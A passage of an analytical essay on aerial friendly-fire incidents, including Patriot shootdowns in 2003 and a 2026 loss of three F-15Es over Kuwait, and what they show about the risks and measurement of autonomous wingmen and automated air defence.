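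Kuwaiti forces also had reason to be nervous, because an Iranian drone had killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba a day earlier. Three men who said they were F-5 pilots claimed on Iranian state television that their low-level raid on a US base in Kuwait had caused the confusion. Binnie reports that they hid their faces and wore no insignia. Central Command mentions attacks by Iranian aircraft, so such a raid is possible, but the men had an obvious interest in taking credit.

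The case's bearing on the argument about autonomy depends on who fired. If a Patriot battery fired, the incident may be a repeat of the failures of 2003. If an F/A-18 pilot fired, a human attacked three friendly aircraft in a row despite having a chance to look more closely, which missile crews lack.

### Errors that software might prevent

| Error | Where it happened | What software might change |
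|---|---|---|
| Mistaking one helicopter for another in a quick visual pass | Iraq, 1994 | It could measure the rotor as well as the shape |
| Losing track of friendly aircraft | Iraq, 1994; Red Sea, 2024 | It could keep the label, if the shared tracks still arrive |
| Treating an aircraft as a missile | Both Patriot cases; Red Sea, 2024 | In 2003 the software itself made this error |
| Treating a missing IFF reply as strong evidence | Iraq, 1994; Tornado, 2003 | It would follow whatever rule its programmers wrote |

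Software is most useful when people forget or overlook information already held in their own side's computers. In 1994 the E-3's systems had the helicopters' identity minutes earlier, and in 2024 the carrier's crew knew which jets to expect. A program that blocked shots at any contact near a friendly aircraft's last known position might have prevented both incidents. It would need no authority to choose targets. But it would sometimes protect an enemy in the same place, and a captain under missile attack might not accept that risk.

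An autonomous wingman would gain little from the same program if jamming had cut it off from those tracks.

### One mistake across a fleet

A single human error can also lead to attacks on several aircraft. The F-15 pilots attacked both helicopters, the *Gettysburg* fired at both jets, and a single Kuwaiti pilot may have shot down all three F-15Es. In each case, the later shots followed from the same wrong belief and were not independent decisions, just as the first pilot's confirmation in 1994 was not an independent check. However, the mistake did not spread beyond the crew that made it.

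A flaw in shared software can affect every aircraft that carries it. Suppose 100 pilots each have a 1 per cent chance of mistaking a friendly fighter with unusual fuel tanks for an enemy, and their errors are independent. On average one pilot errs, and the chance that ten or more do is less than one in ten million. Now suppose 100 autonomous wingmen run the same program, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the program cannot recognise the tanks. The average is still one error, but there is a 1 per cent chance that all 100 wingmen will mistake the fighter for an enemy.

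Real pilots are not fully independent, because they share training and orders, and real wingmen see the same aircraft from different angles. Still, the Patriot batteries of 2003 came close to all making the same error. The over-broad definition of an anti-radiation missile was part of the system, so another battery might also have shot down a Tornado that flew past it the same way with a dead transponder.

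Supporters of automation can reply that shared software is also easier to correct. Engineers can send a fix to every wingman overnight, while retraining hundreds of pilots takes months and some will forget. This is a real advantage in a long war but does little for the first battle, because someone has to notice the error, trace it and test the correction. The second Patriot shootdown came ten days after the first, although everyone involved knew something had gone wrong.

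Commanders could limit the damage by allowing each group of wingmen only a few shots before a person reviews the results, or by running different recognition programs on different aircraft. The reviews would slow the fleet down, and different programs would help less if they were trained on the same library of radar echoes.

### Whether missile defence is a precedent

Advocates often cite systems such as Patriot and Aegis to show that armed forces already let machines choose targets in the air. The best evidence for that view is Patriot's record in 2003, when it engaged all nine real missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of those engagements as certain successes and one as a probable success.

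Shooting down missiles is easier to justify than shooting down aircraft, because nobody is aboard a missile and holding fire for even a minute can lead to deaths. A ballistic missile also flies several times faster than any fighter and follows a path that no aircraft can copy, so a correct track is usually enough to identify it. But a friendly F-15 and an enemy fighter can fly at the same speed and height.

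However, the safety of an automatic mode for missiles depends on how reliably the system can tell aircraft from missiles. In all three missile-defence shootdowns described here, the system classified an aircraft as a missile. Cruise missiles and anti-radiation missiles are harder to tell from aircraft than ballistic missiles are, because they can fly at aircraft speeds. Missile defence is thus a fair precedent for letting a machine fire briefly, in defence of something, at objects that are plainly missiles, but a poor one for sending a wingman to find and attack fighters, where the machine has to distinguish between friendly and enemy aircraft every time.

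Friendly fire is no rarer on the ground than in the air. It killed 35 of the 148 Americans who died in combat in the 1991 Gulf War, mostly in attacks on vehicles and troops. In March 2003, two American A-10 pilots attacked a British armoured patrol in southern Iraq and killed a soldier because they mistook the patrol's orange recognition panels for rockets. Most vehicles cannot answer a coded query as aircraft can, but their position is better evidence of which side they belong to. An autonomous weapon targeting tanks well behind enemy lines may therefore be less likely to hit its own side than one targeting fighters that friendly aircraft are also chasing.

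### The missing denominator

A list of shootdowns alone cannot show how often a force misidentifies its own aircraft. The rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of occasions on which one was possible, and it varies greatly depending on what is counted. The two Patriot errors of 2003 give these results.

| What counts as an occasion | Number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Each engagement of a missile or a friendly aircraft | 11 | 18% |
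| Each coalition sortie | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Each time a battery observed a friendly aircraft | 2 million, for example | 1 in 1 million |

The last figure is illustrative but realistic. The Defense Science Board noted that, with up to 60 Patriot units in the field, there may have been millions of such observations, so even very unlikely failures could cause a shootdown. The arithmetic is correct in both the first and third rows, so a critic can quote the first and a manufacturer the third.

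The war with Iran poses the same difficulty. American forces flew nearly 36,000 combat sorties in its main phase, and American and allied defences intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion* (2026). Three F-15Es lost in 36,000 sorties is one aircraft per 12,000 sorties, or one mistake per 36,000 if a single mistake caused all three losses. Most of those sorties probably never came near a Kuwaiti fighter, so the risk for those that did was higher. The count of losses is also unsettled. The Congressional Research Service listed 42 American aircraft lost or damaged from all causes in May, according to Air Force Times (2026), and 81 by October, partly because the fighting continued.

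A fair comparison between people and machines requires counting enemies attacked, enemies let through, friends attacked and friends spared. Incident lists record only the friends attacked, so they omit cases in which a pilot got no IFF reply, flew closer, saw an ally and held fire.

The number of friendly forces attacked cannot be the only measure either, because a wingman that never fired would have a perfect record. The drone that hit Port Shuaiba had gone undetected, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*, although the defences intercepted most of the Iranian weapons. A system that fires more readily at doubtful contacts lets fewer enemies through but hits more friendly forces. Two systems can be compared only if the numbers of enemies missed and friendly forces hit are known for both, on contacts of similar difficulty.

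Air forces could collect much of this data. Fighters, ships and radar aircraft already record their tracks, and analysts can usually work out after a mission which contacts were friendly. Unarmed test flights, like those near busy airways, could then show how many of these friendly aircraft an autonomous wingman's software would have attacked.
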